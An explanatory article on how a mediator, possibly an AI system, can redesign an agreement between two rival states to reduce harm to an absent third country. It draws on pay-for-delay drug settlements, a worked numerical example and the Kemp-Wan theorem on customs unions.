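# How an AI mediator can change a deal between rivals to spare outside parties

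## What does it mean to redesign a deal for the sake of outsiders?

When two states settle a dispute, they often affect countries that took no part in the talks. Rivals who agree to pull missiles back from their common border may station them closer to a neighbour, and a smaller exporter may lose customers to a trade pact. Mediators, the neutral parties who help two sides agree on terms but cannot decide for them, usually look for a deal that leaves both signatories better off than no deal would. Some now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for part of this work, and an AI system could also act as the mediator. Redesigning a deal for the sake of outsiders means looking for other terms that harm the absent country less and that both rivals would still sign.

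### Parasitic value creation

Negotiation teachers tell their students to "create value", which mostly means trading concessions across issues. In this technique, called logrolling, each side gives way on what matters less to it and gets its way on what matters more. Max Bazerman, who teaches negotiation at Harvard Business School, thinks this is generally good, but warns that two parties can both gain from such a trade while producing nothing new, because their gain comes from people outside the negotiation. He calls this parasitic value creation, a term he dates to a 1997 publication with James Gillespie.

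Bazerman explained the idea under oath as an expert witness for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator. The case, *In the Matter of Impax Laboratories, Inc* (2017), concerned a patent dispute between Endo, which sold the painkiller Opana ER, and Impax, which wanted to sell a cheaper generic version. Their settlement allowed Impax to enter the market in January 2013, and Endo also gave Impax other things of value, including a promise not to launch its own competing generic.

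In Bazerman's account, keeping a generic off the market is worth far more to the brand company than entry is worth to the generic company, perhaps three, five or ten times as much. When the two bargain only over the entry date, a later date helps the brand company and hurts the generic company. Adding any second issue, such as a payment, lets them trade. Suppose a month's delay is worth 5 to the brand company and costs the generic company 1. Any payment between 1 and 5 from the brand company to the generic company then leaves both better off, while patients pay the brand price for another month.

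In the FTC's *Pay-for-Delay* (2010), staff had already estimated that such settlements cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year, and called them "win-win" for the companies. According to the report, settlements with a payment kept generics out for nearly 17 months longer, on average, than settlements without one, and a medicine that cost $300 a month under its brand name might cost as little as $30 as a generic.

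In 2021, the European Union accused Volkswagen and BMW of agreeing to delay cleaner diesel technology, which lowered their production costs and raised the public's healthcare costs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Thinking Beyond the Bargaining Table* to introduce negotiation externalities, the harms or benefits of an agreement to people who did not negotiate it. (A ceasefire, for example, may benefit a neighbour by reopening its trade route.) They reserve the term "external party" for someone whom the agreement predictably affects and who has neither a seat nor a representative in the negotiation. This excludes negotiators' constituents, who are represented, and mediators, who are present but have no stake in the outcome.

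Losses of this kind are easy to miss, partly because of how negotiators draw their options. The usual chart has one axis for the value to each party at the table, and a good trade moves the point up and to the right. As Bazerman pointed out to the FTC judge, the chart has no axis for the absent party. The Program on Negotiation's *Dealmaking*, an article from a research consortium based at Harvard Law School, describes another way such losses are overlooked. The drug company Merck sold two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, which raised their prices at least tenfold while Merck went on making them under contract. In an experiment that mimicked the sale, Bazerman and three colleagues found that participants forgave a price rise made through a sale more readily than a much smaller direct one. Participants who could compare the two versions did see the ethical problem. This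 is one experiment, and its participants were judging a deal rather than making one, but it offers some hope that a mediator could help by showing alternatives side by side.

### The parties and the mediator's power

Two rivals, A and B, negotiate over several issues, and no deal takes effect unless both consent. An outsider, C, is affected by the deal but cannot join the talks or veto the result. A package is a set of terms that settles every issue. The mediator can propose any package but cannot impose one. The final deal can therefore reflect C's interests only through a package that A and B would accept anyway or that someone persuades them to accept.

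Jeffrey Seul, a mediator and Harvard Law School lecturer, described a similarly limited role for today's systems at a session hosted by Harvard's Belfer Center. He said he had used language models to identify blind spots and generate options, and he wanted them to support human judgement rather than replace it. A loss to a country that nobody in the room represents is a plausible blind spot. Seul also worried that AI oversimplifies moral reasoning in conflicts over sacred values. That worry applies to any attempt to write a state's interests down as numbers, including the one below.

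Neutrality here means neutrality between A and B. If the mediator keeps raising C's losses, the rivals may start to see it as C's advocate. It would probably do better to get their agreement at the outset that effects on outsiders belong on the agenda.

### Where to start counting

Whether a deal between A and B harms C depends on what one compares it with. One could compare C's position under the deal with what C has now, what C could expect if A and B signed nothing, or what C has a right to. These comparisons can give quite different answers.

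In the drug settlements, consumers' loss varies widely with what it is measured against. Compared with what they pay now, consumers lose nothing from a delayed generic, since they already pay the brand price. FTC staff compared settlements that included a payment with settlements that did not. By that measure, consumers lose about 17 months of cheap medicine. If the standard is what consumers have a right to, the loss depends on whether the patent was valid, which a settlement leaves undecided. The FTC staff conceded that without payments some companies would have kept litigating, but defended their benchmark by arguing that payment-free settlements tend to reflect the strength of the patent. Their $3.5 billion estimate ranged from $0.6 billion to $7.5 billion under other assumptions about the length of delay and the number of settlements.

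The Impax hearing was partly about the same issue. Impax argued that no date earlier than January 2013 had been possible, which would mean the payments did not make patients wait any longer. Bazerman replied that a company willing to accept that date and also make payments that turned out to total $102 million would have accepted an earlier date if it had not had to pay. By his account, Impax's own two experts disagreed, one treating January 2013 as the obvious date in any event and the other implying that the side deals had moved it. Bazerman was the FTC's witness, and nobody can observe the date the companies would have chosen without the payments. Still, a federal appeals court upheld the commission's opinion against Impax, according to the FTC's *Pay-for-Delay* case page.

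For a deal between states, the most useful starting point is the no-deal baseline, which is what each party would have if the rivals signed nothing. Comparing the deal with this baseline isolates the effects of the deal itself. Suppose the rivals' arms race, left alone, would make C 3 units worse off than it is today. If we compared the deal with today instead, we would attribute that loss to even a harmless agreement. For A and B, the no-deal baseline is also the point below which they would rather walk away, which negotiation theorists call a party's reservation value. C cannot walk away from anything, so its baseline is only used to measure how the deal affects it.

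A weakness of the no-deal baseline is that rivals can lower it by announcing that they will move their missiles towards C with or without a deal. If the threat is credible, the same move inside a deal no longer counts as a loss to C. But an older treaty might have promised C that no missiles would stand within range, and measured against that right, C loses whether or not there is a deal. A mediator that uses the no-deal baseline therefore has to ask whether the rivals are honest about what they would do without a deal, and it should separately record anything C can claim as a right.

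### A worked example

The figures in the following example are invented. A and B are negotiating over three issues, each with two options. The numbers are gains and losses compared with no deal, in the order A, B, C.

- They can move the weapons that they withdraw towards C (4, 4, -6) or destroy them (2, 5, 0).
- Inspections can be light (1, 2, 0) or intrusive (3, 1, 0).
- Trade terms can be wide (2, 2, -1), which costs C some of its exports, or narrow (1, 1, 0).

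A would rather keep the weapons, and B would rather see them gone. A also cares a lot about intrusive inspections, while B mildly prefers light ones. The example assumes that values add up across issues and that one unit is worth the same to all three states. Real states would contest both assumptions. Three issues with two options each make eight packages.

| Weapons | Inspections | Trade | A | B | C | Sum |
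|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moved (draft deal) | light | wide | 7 | 8 | -7 | 8 |
| moved | light | narrow | 6 | 7 | -6 | 7 |
| moved | intrusive | wide | 9 | 7 | -7 | 9 |
| moved | intrusive | narrow | 8 | 6 | -6 | 8 |
| destroyed | light | wide | 5 | 9 | -1 | 13 |
| destroyed | light | narrow | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| destroyed | intrusive | wide | 7 | 8 | -1 | 14 |
| destroyed | intrusive | narrow | 6 | 7 | 0 | 13 |

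The rivals have drafted the package in the top row, which gives them 7 and 8, while C loses 7. The deal looks finished to the rivals because no other package in the table would make one of them better off without making the other worse off.

### Three remedies

A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. The draft is a Pareto improvement over no deal if we count only A and B, but not if we also count C, because it leaves C worse off.

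The best remedy, where it exists, is a redesign that leaves the rivals no worse off. Here A and B could destroy the weapons instead of moving them and accept intrusive inspections instead of light ones. A loses 2 and B gains 1 from destruction, while A gains 2 and B loses 1 from intrusive inspections. The rivals still have 7 and 8, and C's loss falls from 7 to 1, so the new package is a Pareto improvement on the draft. On a chart with axes for A and B alone, both packages sit at the same point, so a mediator who worked from that chart would have no reason to prefer either. The swap depends on A and B caring about the issues to different degrees, and many disputes will not offer one that balances so exactly.

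C still loses 1 through the wide trade terms. Removing that loss requires a redesign that leaves the rivals somewhat worse off. With narrow trade terms, each rival gives up 1 and the outcome is (6, 7, 0). Both remain far above their no-deal baseline, so they could accept this package. But neither has a selfish reason to prefer it to the draft they already have, so the mediator has to persuade them.

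Drug companies have signed deals of roughly this kind. Of the 218 final patent settlements they filed with the FTC in fiscal years 2004 to 2009, 152 did not combine a payment with a delay. Those companies could still save the cost of litigation, though they presumably gave up some of the profit that a longer delay would have brought. In the Opana talks, Impax feared that Endo would switch patients to a new formulation before the generic arrived, so it asked for the right to enter earlier if that happened. Endo instead offered to compensate Impax with money, using a formula. Either clause gave Impax some protection, but in Bazerman's opinion the early-entry clause would have been much more likely to bring patients a generic sooner. It would also have threatened Endo's hold on the market, which may be why Endo preferred to pay.

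The remaining remedy is a side payment to C. If A and B keep the draft, compensating C fully takes 7 of their combined 15 units and leaves them 8. If they first make the swap, which leaves their total at 15, they owe C only 1 and keep 14, more than the 13 that narrow trade terms would leave them. In this example, then, the rivals do best by redesigning the deal first and paying C for the harm that remains. A payment alone would also leave the missiles where they are, and C might not regard 7 units of money as making up for them. Measuring everything in a common unit hides that possibility.

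The Kaldor-Hicks test, a well-known standard in economics named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, passes a change if the gainers could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they actually do. The draft passes because A and B together gain 15 units and C loses 7, and every other package in the table passes too. Bazerman's advice, as reported by the Program on Negotiation, is close to this test: negotiators should ask whether an agreement brings a net increase in value to society, and should generally feel good about signing if it does. A and B could sign the draft on that basis and leave C with its loss, a result that critics of the test find hard to accept. The advice becomes more demanding if the rivals apply it to all eight packages instead of the draft alone. The draft adds 8 units across the three states, while the package with destroyed weapons, intrusive inspections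 and wide trade adds 14 and leaves neither rival worse off.

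## When do terms exist that spare outsiders and keep both rivals' gains?

In the worked example, A and B could destroy their weapons instead of moving them towards C, and intrusive inspections made up for what A lost by the change. Whether a mediator can find similar terms in another dispute depends on why the draft hurts the outsider and how much value any package could produce in total for the three countries.

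### Harm as a by-product and harm as the source of the gain

When A and B pull missiles back from their common border, they gain because each is safer from the other. C loses because of where the missiles go next, but its loss doesn't make A or B any safer. They would be just as safe from each other if they scrapped the missiles, so a redesigned deal might spare C and keep both rivals' gains.

Now suppose that A and B both export a mineral that C needs, and they agree to raise the price. Each earns 5 more. C pays those 10 units and loses another 2 because it can no longer afford as much of the mineral. A and B's gain comes from C's loss, since their extra revenue is C's extra spending. Terms that restored C's old price would also return A and B to their old revenue. The same is true of an agreement to partition C's territory, because A and B gain the land that C loses. Bazerman's parasitic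 value creation is this kind of harm.

A rough test is whether A and B would still want the term if it somehow did C no harm. They would still want the missiles gone from the border, but sellers would not want a price rise that cost the buyer nothing, because it would earn them nothing.

A mediator could offer the exporters something else in place of the high price, such as a trade deal worth 10 to them. But they could have signed that deal and kept the high price too, so they would still be giving something up. C could also pay them to drop the agreement. Konishi, Kowalczyk and Sjöström (2003), in *Free Trade, Customs Unions, and Transfers*, describe a similar bargain over tariffs. A large country may do better in a tariff war than under free trade, but its partner loses more than the large country gains, so the partner can pay it to stop and still be better off. In the mineral example,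 the exporters earn 10 from the high price and C loses 12, so C could pay them 11 to drop it. If the exporters split the money equally, all three countries would be better off than under the price agreement, but C would still be 11 worse off than if the exporters had made no agreement.

Trade agreements often mix the two kinds of harm. When A and B cut tariffs only on each other's goods, part of their gain comes from trading more with each other. But their buyers also turn away from C's goods, as Panagariya explains in *Preferential Trade Liberalization*, a survey of the theory. If A and B are large enough that C depends on selling to them, C has to lower its prices, and A and B gain at C's expense.

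Panagariya also reports a model by the economist Pravin Krishna in which governments care only about their own firms' profits. Each government gains access to its partner's market and gives up a share of its own. These roughly cancel out, so the two countries' firms gain mainly from the business they take from the outside country. In this model, the more trade a pact diverts from outsiders, the more likely both governments are to accept it. Real governments care about more than profits, but where the model is close to the truth, a mediator who prevents the harm to outsiders also takes away much of the governments' reason to sign.

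### The condition when the parties can pay each other

Suppose money can move freely between A, B and C, and one unit is worth the same to each. The draft gives A 7 and B 8, for a total of 15. A redesign that keeps those gains and spares C must leave A with at least 7, B with at least 8 and C with at least 0. Payments between the countries don't change the total, so the redesign must produce at least 15 across all three.

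Conversely, if some package produces a total of 15 or more, payments among the three can bring A to exactly 7 and B to exactly 8. C then gets the total minus 15, which cannot be negative. In general, terms that preserve both rivals' draft gains and leave C unharmed exist exactly when some package's total is at least the rivals' joint gain from the draft.

In the worked example, the largest total is 14, from destroyed weapons, intrusive inspections and wide trade. That is 1 short of 15, so A and B can spare C fully only if they give up 1 between them.

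The shortfall can also be calculated from C's loss. The draft gives the rivals 15, but C loses 7, so the total gain is only 8. To spare C without reducing the rivals' gains, a redesign has to create 7 in new value. The swap of destruction and intrusive inspections creates 6, which leaves a shortfall of 1.

Under this arithmetic, C can end up paying the rivals. If a ceasefire reopened C's trade route, for example, C's benefit would count towards the total, and A and B could reach their draft gains only by collecting some of it. C is not in the talks and has not agreed to pay. Unless it agrees, a mediator should leave C's benefits out of the total and subtract only its losses. No package in the worked example benefits C, so this does not change the answer there.

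The condition also depends on which draft the rivals wrote. Suppose they had drafted a deal with destroyed weapons, light inspections and wide trade, which gives A 5 and B 9, a joint gain of 14. They could then spare C and keep both their gains by switching to intrusive inspections, which gives A 7 and B 8, and having A pay 1 to B and 1 to C. If they had instead drafted a deal with moved weapons, intrusive inspections and wide trade, A would get 9 and B 7. The joint gain they need to keep would rise to 16, and sparing C would reduce it by 2.

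A and B can get at most 16 together from any package in the table. Once they have found a package that gives them 16, they can almost never spare C without giving up some of their gains. If no package benefits C, the total for all three parties cannot exceed what A and B get, so it reaches 16 only if a package that does not harm C also gives A and B 16. Rivals can therefore mostly spare C without giving up gains when they have left some gains unclaimed. It also seems wise for a mediator to raise C's losses before A and B have a draft, since they will compare every later proposal with it.

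The requirement is much weaker if a redesign only has to beat no deal. Any package with a total above zero meets it, because the parties can divide that total so that each gets a share. This is the Kaldor-Hicks test with the compensation actually paid. All eight packages in the worked example pass, but the mineral agreement fails because its total is -2, and returning to the old price only brings the total back to zero.

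| Largest total that any package offers | What A and B can get if C loses nothing |
|---|---|
| 15 or more | at least their draft gains of 7 and 8 |
| above 0 but below 15 | more than with no deal, but less together than the draft gives them |
| 0 or less | no more than with no deal |

### When payments are impossible

If governments can't or won't pay each other or C, a single package has to give A at least 7 and B at least 8 without any loss to C. Two packages in the table avoid harming C, and both combine destroyed weapons with narrow trade. A gets 4 and B gets 8 with light inspections, while A gets 6 and B gets 7 with intrusive ones. Either package would be better than no deal, but both give A less than 7.

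Without payments, a large total does not ensure that both rivals will accept a package. Suppose another package gave A 3, B 14 and C 0. Its total of 17 is well above 15, and B could win A over with a payment of 4. If B cannot pay, A will prefer the draft. Logrolling can partly replace the payment if B can give way on another issue that A values highly. It is less precise than payment because the issues cannot be divided as finely as money.

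In an intermediate case, A and B can pay each other but nobody pays C. The package itself must then leave C unharmed, and A and B share the gains from it, which are at most 13 in the worked example. Economists have studied this case closely for one type of agreement, the customs union, and have proved that there are always terms that leave outsiders unharmed and members better off than with no deal.

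### The Kemp-Wan theorem

The members of a customs union abolish tariffs on each other's goods and charge a common tariff on goods from everywhere else. Such a union can easily hurt outsiders. Suppose country A charges a tariff of 4 a tonne on imported steel, which country C sells at 10 and country B at 12. A's buyers choose C's steel because it costs them 14, while B's would cost 16. If A drops the tariff for B alone, B's steel costs 12 and they switch. They save 2 a tonne, but A's treasury loses 4 in tariff revenue, and the difference covers B's higher production cost. C has lost customers to a less efficient producer. The economist Jacob Viner named this trade diversion in 1950. In the opposite case, which he called trade creation, B's steel replaces more expensive steel that A used to make itself.

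Kemp and Wan (1976), in *An elementary proposition concerning the formation of customs unions*, proved that any group of countries can form a customs union that leaves no country, inside or outside, worse off than before, whatever tariffs are already in place. The members do this by setting a suitable common tariff and making payments among themselves. Panagariya traces the idea to a 1964 statement by Kemp and credits Michihiro Ohyama with an earlier proof in 1972.

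In the first step of the proof, the members arrange to buy the same quantity of every good from the rest of the world as before, and to sell the same quantity to it. Other countries then face the same demand for their exports and the same supply of their imports, so the old world prices still balance supply and demand. As long as those countries keep their own tariffs unchanged, they are exactly as well off as before.

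The union's members remove all tariffs on each other. Their supply is their own output plus the fixed quantities from outside, and a single set of internal prices settles where demand equals that supply. The common external tariff on each good is the gap between its internal price and its world price. It will often have to be lower than the old tariff. In the steel example, a tariff of 2 on C's steel would bring its price to 12, the same as B's, so A's buyers could take as much from C as before. Because steel is now cheaper in A, they may also want more of it, and B can supply the extra.

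It remains to show that the members are no worse off as a group. Grinols and Silva (2003), in *An Enhancement of Modern Free Trade Area Theory*, do this by valuing everything at the new internal prices and splitting each member's change in welfare into three parts:

- **Production.** Firms choose the output that is worth most at the new prices. They could have kept their old output, so the new output is worth at least as much.
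- **Consumption.** Consumers could reach their old standard of living by buying their old basket of goods. They may find a cheaper basket that is just as good, and they never need a dearer one.
- **Trade.** Each member's net imports change, and at the new prices this change may be worth more or less than zero.

For a member i, with p for the new prices and z for its net imports of every good, this gives:

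change in welfare of i = production gain + consumption gain + p × (new z − old z)

The trade parts cancel when we add up all members, because one member's imports from another are the other's exports, and the union has frozen its trade with the outside. The members' joint change in welfare is therefore the sum of the production and consumption gains, which cannot be negative.

One member can still lose, because its own trade part may be negative. Panagariya shows that if the members' trade with each other is roughly balanced, the loser tends to be the one that started with higher tariffs, since it gives up more revenue on its partner's goods than its partner gives up on its own. But the joint change is never negative, so the members who gain can always make up the loss, and they have something left over whenever the joint change is positive.

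How much the members can gain depends on how far their prices differ at the start. *Non-Preferential Trading Clubs* (Raimondos-Møller and Woodland, 2004) studies groups of countries that pay each other and adjust their tariffs together while holding world prices fixed. It proves that, under mild assumptions, such a group can make every member strictly better off if and only if domestic prices differ among its members. If a machine sells for 12 in A and 10 in B, moving one from B to A creates a gain of 2 at no loss to C. Once prices are equal, any further gain for A and B has to come from a change in their trade with outsiders.

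Each country in that paper's clubs charges the same tariff on a good wherever it comes from, including from other members. The clubs reach the same prices, consumption and welfare as a Kemp-Wan union, and only the tariff revenues and the payments differ. So A and B could, at least in theory, get these gains without discriminating against C.

The theorem compares the union with no union. It shows that A and B can gain, or at least lose nothing, while C stays where it was. It doesn't show that they would gain as much as from a union that shifted prices against C. Kemp and Wan proved that customs unions meet the lower bar in the earlier table. Whether they also meet the higher one depends on how much of the rivals' draft gain came from C.

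### How much the members should pay each other

Kemp and Wan's argument shows that suitable payments exist but leaves their size open. Grinols (1981), in *An extension of the Kemp-Wan theorem on the formation of customs unions*, supplied a formula. Each member receives the value of its old net imports at the new prices:

payment to i = p × (old z)

Suppose A used to import 10 tonnes of steel and export 10 tonnes of wheat, both at a price of 1 per tonne. Under the union, steel rises to 1.2 and wheat stays at 1. A's old imports now cost 12 while its old exports still earn 10, so A receives 2. If B had the opposite trade, B pays A 2. Each can then afford exactly what it consumed before, and will switch to something else only if it prefers it.

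The payments also balance. In a union that trades with outsiders, they add up to the net value of the union's frozen outside trade at internal prices. The imports and exports in that trade are worth the same at world prices, so the net value at internal prices equals the revenue from the common tariff. By pooling this revenue, the members can fund all the payments. If every country in the world joins, one country's imports are another's exports, so the payments add up to zero, as Konishi and colleagues show.

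The formula is useful to a mediator because it relies on trade records and prices. Nobody has to reveal how much they value the deal, so A and B cannot get a bigger payment by overstating their losses. A and B could still distort their trade before the union forms, because the payments depend on that earlier trade, and Konishi and colleagues concede that they have not ruled this out. They also consider the common tariff harder to calculate than the payments. Someone has to forecast how trade with outsiders would shift once the members drop their internal tariffs, then work out which external tariffs would return it to its old level.

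Freezing trade with C protects C but rules out gains from trading more with it. Konishi and colleagues compared harmless customs unions with free trade among all countries, using Grinols's payments in both cases. They found that in any such union, at least one member would do at least as well under free trade for all, and normally better. Including the outsider may therefore offer more than sparing it. But they acknowledge that the members could disagree. A powerful country might prefer the smaller union while its partner insists on free trade for all, and each needs the other's agreement. Their model assumes that the partner's objection would stop the smaller union. They defend this assumption by citing the world trading system's stated preference for equal treatment. A mediator between two hostile states could hardly rely on that.

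### Free trade areas and other extensions

In a free trade area, the members abolish tariffs on each other's goods, but each sets its own tariffs on everyone else's. Governments therefore don't have to agree on a common tariff. But Kemp and Wan's proof no longer works, because different external tariffs lead to different prices inside the area, and importers could bring C's goods in through whichever member has the lowest tariff.

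Arvind Panagariya and Pravin Krishna got around this problem in a 2002 article. Each member sets its tariffs so that its own trade with outsiders stays the same. Rules of origin determine which goods may cross the internal borders duty-free, and they keep C's goods from doing so. In the version that Grinols and Silva use, an existing good qualifies if the member that sends it has added some value to it. Producers in both members can sell wherever the price is highest. Grinols and Silva then treat the same product in two countries as two different goods, and the proof for customs unions applies almost unchanged.

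They also claim that the members of such an area need not pay each other anything if each keeps the tariff revenue it collects. This would be convenient for rivals who distrust each other, but it looks doubtful. Their calculation holds world prices fixed and seems to do the same for the prices members charge each other, which change in Panagariya's diagrams. When A drops its tariff on B's steel, B's exporters can charge more, and they receive money that A's treasury used to collect. A may then end up worse off even though C's sales have not changed. A mediator would do better to assume that A and B may have to pay each other.

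*On the formation of Pareto-improving trading club without income transfer* (Shimomura, Hamada and Endoh, 2005) gives a condition under which a group needs no payments between its members. For each good the members trade with each other, one set of members must be able to adjust a tariff or subsidy on its imports, and another set must be able to adjust one on its exports. These tariffs and subsidies presumably shift income between members in place of cash.

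Most of these proofs assume perfect competition, in which no firm is large enough to influence prices. Kemp and Shimomura, in *The Kemp-Wan Proposition under Increasing Returns to Scale and Oligopolistic Competition*, report that the result also holds when a few large firms dominate and when costs fall as output grows. The idea can also help repair an agreement already in force. Richardson (2023), in *An Elementary Tariff Reform for a Free Trade Area*, identifies a simple tariff reform that moves two countries from a free trade area towards a Kemp-Wan union and leaves nobody worse off.

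### Outsiders who respond and rivals who would rather squeeze them

Kemp and Wan's proof assumes that outsiders don't respond to the union, but a real government might raise its own tariffs when its neighbours form one. Richardson (1995), in *On the Interpretation of the Kemp/Wan Theorem*, gives an example in which outsiders set the tariffs that suit them best against the union, and the union then cannot improve its members' joint welfare.

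Kemp and Shimomura (2001), in *A Second Elementary Proposition Concerning the Formation of Customs Unions*, replied that the conclusion still holds when some outsiders choose their tariffs optimally. As Raimondos-Møller and Woodland explain it, the union commits to a rule instead of a fixed tariff. The rule adjusts the tariff so that, whatever outsiders do, they get the same offers to buy and sell that the members would have made before the union. Outsiders then have no new reason to change their behaviour. A mediator could do the same in other kinds of deal by writing into the terms what A and B will do if C reacts. This works only if C believes that A and B will follow the rule.

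More basically, A and B may not want harmless terms. Ritzberger (1990), in *Customs unions and economic communities*, objects that Kemp and Wan leave out the incentive a union may have to move world markets in its own favour. A large union can force C's prices down by buying less from C, but it gives up the gain from those lower prices if it freezes its outside trade. Its members may therefore do better under a harmful union than a harmless one, even if the harmless one is better for them than no union.

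Winters (1997) subtitled *Regionalism and the Rest of the World* "The Irrelevance of the Kemp-Wan Theorem." The theorem is a poor guide to how outsiders have actually fared, because it shows that harmless tariffs exist, and a real union may have set different ones. Steady exports from C would not show that a union had done it no harm, either. The proof holds both exports and imports of each good fixed, at unchanged prices. If C kept up its sales only by cutting its prices, its export volumes would be the same but it would be poorer.

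*Can a Preferential Trade Agreement Benefit Neighbor Countries without Compensating Them?* (Endoh, Hamada and Shimomura, 2008) summarises two later studies by Won Chang and L. Alan Winters that looked at prices directly. When Spain joined the European Community, the prices of outsiders' exports to Spain fell relative to the prices of its new partners' exports. The creation of Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, coincided with significantly worse terms of trade for non-members, meaning that their exports bought fewer imports.

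### Agreements that leave the outside tariff alone

Endoh and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for this pattern. They observe that countries seldom, if ever, negotiate a preferential trade agreement that includes concessions for the rest of the world. So they asked whether such an agreement could leave everyone at least as well off if the members cut tariffs on each other and left their tariffs on outsiders unchanged.

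In their simplest model, there are two goods and three countries. B exports steel to A, A exports wheat to B, and C, like B, sells steel and buys wheat. A and B cut their tariffs on each other's goods, and both gain. If the prices C faces stayed the same, A and B would want more of both goods because they are richer. B would also switch some of its spending from steel to wheat, because A's wheat is now cheaper for B and B's steel sells for more in A. There would then be too little wheat, so its price has to rise relative to steel's. This leaves C worse off, because it sells steel to buy wheat.

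Payments between A and B do not change this result. Endoh and colleagues find a similar result with three goods if people buy more of each good as they grow richer, the goods are substitutes, and tariffs start small. In the special case where governments have already used taxes and subsidies to correct the distortions in their own economies, the members' gains equal the outsider's losses. A and B would then gain only what they take from C, as the mineral exporters do.

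They also found exceptions. In the two-good model, C gains if A is a hub that resells C's goods to B, as Singapore and Hong Kong do with other countries' goods, because a tariff cut between A and B also makes it cheaper for C's goods to reach B. C may also benefit if people use its exports together with what A and B trade, as with fuel and engines, though the authors only suggest that an agreement could benefit everyone in this case.

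This is consistent with Kemp and Wan, who let the members change their external tariff. Endoh and colleagues assume that the members can't change it, and terms that don't harm outsiders then generally don't exist. A mediator who discusses only what A and B will do for each other could therefore check every package on the agenda and find none that spares C, even though a small cut in their tariff on C's goods might have been enough.

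International trade law does not require customs unions to preserve outsiders' trade. Article XXIV of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows customs unions if duties on outsiders "shall not on the whole be higher or more restrictive" than before. A union that leaves its external tariffs unchanged can satisfy this rule and still divert trade from C. It would often have to lower those tariffs to hold C's sales steady. Raimondos-Møller and Woodland note that John McMillan and T. N. Srinivasan have each proposed rewriting the article along Kemp-Wan lines.

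In the worked example, A and B chose between wide trade terms, worth (2, 2, -1), and narrow ones, worth (1, 1, 0). The theorem suggests a third option, in which A and B trade widely with each other and lower their tariffs on C's goods just enough for C to sell as much as before at the same prices. The theorem alone doesn't show what this would be worth to the rivals, only that together they need not lose by it. If it were worth the same 4 units to them as wide trade, then with destroyed weapons and intrusive inspections they would have their full 15 and C would lose nothing. If 1 of wide trade's 4 units had come from C's lower prices, the rivals would have 14 under the third option. This is the same as they would keep if they chose wide trade and paid C for its loss, and 1 more than they would get from narrow trade if paying C were impossible.

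## How would a mediator search for such terms?

The worked example gives the value of every option to A, B and C. A mediator in real talks starts with two governments, a list of disputes and perhaps a draft agreement. It has to learn what each side cares about, estimate what C would lose, and put together packages that A and B have not thought of.

### From an agenda to a common draft

The mediator first lists the issues and the options for each, including options that neither rival has proposed. If A and B have only argued about where to move their weapons, the mediator adds the option of destroying them.

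The mediator then asks each rival, in private, about its priorities. Most governments could say which of two packages they would rather have, though few could say that intrusive inspections are worth 3 units to them. The mediator might ask A whether it would destroy its weapons in return for intrusive inspections. In the example A would be indifferent, because it loses 2 and gains 2. The mediator can then make the trade slightly better or worse and ask again, to work out how much one issue matters to A compared with another. Market researchers do something similar in conjoint analysis, where people rate whole packages and the analyst infers how much each feature matters to them.

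C is not in the talks, so nobody can ask it these questions. The mediator has to make its own estimate of C's loss under each option, and the estimate may be wrong.

Next, the mediator combines options into packages and drops the poor ones. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (Robu and Klein, 2025) describes a way to do this from rankings alone, so neither side has to assign numerical values. The mediator goes down A's ranking from the top and drops a package if B prefers one already kept. In the example, this leaves the package worth 9 to A and 7 to B, the one worth 7 and 8, and the one worth 5 and 9.

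But it also removes both packages that do C no harm, (6, 7, 0) and (4, 8, 0), before the mediator has considered C. To avoid this, the mediator can treat C's estimated loss as a third ranking and drop a package only if another is at least as good for all three countries and better for at least one. This rule removes the draft, because (7, 8, -1) is better for C and no worse for the rivals, and it keeps both harmless packages.

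The mediator takes the remaining packages to A and B separately and asks each whether it would sign if the other did. It announces a package only when both have said yes. A can therefore tell the mediator that it would destroy its weapons, and B will find out only if B has also agreed to the terms that go with that concession. The mediator writes what both accept into a single draft and starts the search again from that draft.

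Solly Zuckerman, a British scientist, used a single draft in the talks that set up the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre shared by East and West during the Cold War. He merged the competing proposals into one charter with many blanks, and the negotiators adjusted it until everyone could accept it. They also agreed to treat no term as settled until they had settled all of them.

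That rule matters for C, as the example shows. Suppose the mediator tries to improve the draft, worth 7 to A and 8 to B, by changing one issue at a time:

- Destroying the weapons gives A 5 and B 9, so A refuses.
- Intrusive inspections give A 9 and B 7, so B refuses.
- Narrow trade terms give A 6 and B 7, so both refuse.

If the mediator proposes destruction and intrusive inspections together, A and B are back at 7 and 8, and C's loss falls from 7 to 1. A mediator that proposes these changes one at a time might miss this package and conclude that the rivals will accept no other deal. Rivals who settle each issue before they open the next will never consider it either. A mediator should therefore propose changes in pairs or larger bundles, and when a rival rejects one, ask what it would want in return for accepting.

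### Reopening a deal without risking it

Rivals who have spent months on a draft may worry that they will lose it if they let anyone reopen it. Raiffa (1985), in *Post-settlement settlements*, suggested a way to avoid that risk. The parties first reach an agreement. Then, as Weiss explains in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, they ask each other whether they could improve it before carrying it out. The first agreement stands unless both prefer a new one, so neither can end up with less than it already has.

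Most people refuse an offer to improve a deal they have already made. *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* (Cray and Kersten, 1999) studied pairs who used an online system called INSPIRE to play a maker of bicycle parts and a bicycle manufacturer. They bargained over price, delivery, payment and returns, with 180 possible packages. If a pair's deal could be improved for one side without hurting the other, the system showed them up to five packages from the Pareto frontier and invited them to continue, with their existing deal as the floor.

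Of 528 participants who reached a deal, 318 had one that they could have improved. Only 66 of them tried, and 39.4% of those still did not end up with an efficient deal. About 40 people did, or one in eight of those who could have gained. Those who tried had sent more offers during the talks, and more with a message attached. How friendly they found the other side and how much time they had left made no difference to whether they tried. The participants were bargaining for fictional companies, and a government with real interests at stake might try harder.

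Kersten and Mallory (1998), in *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation*, think that refusing the new package can be reasonable. People may find it unfair, distrust a solution that a computer produced, or want to be finished. Some concerns only emerge during the talks. Someone who wants to be compassionate may give up more than her stated priorities would suggest, and a system that relies on priorities collected beforehand cannot account for this. Kersten and Mallory conclude that software should help negotiators compare packages and understand their own aims instead of steering them to a solution. They recognise that this explanation is almost too flexible, because adding another concern afterwards can always make a bad deal look efficient. Still, a mediator whose proposal fails should at least check whether its list of issues is complete.

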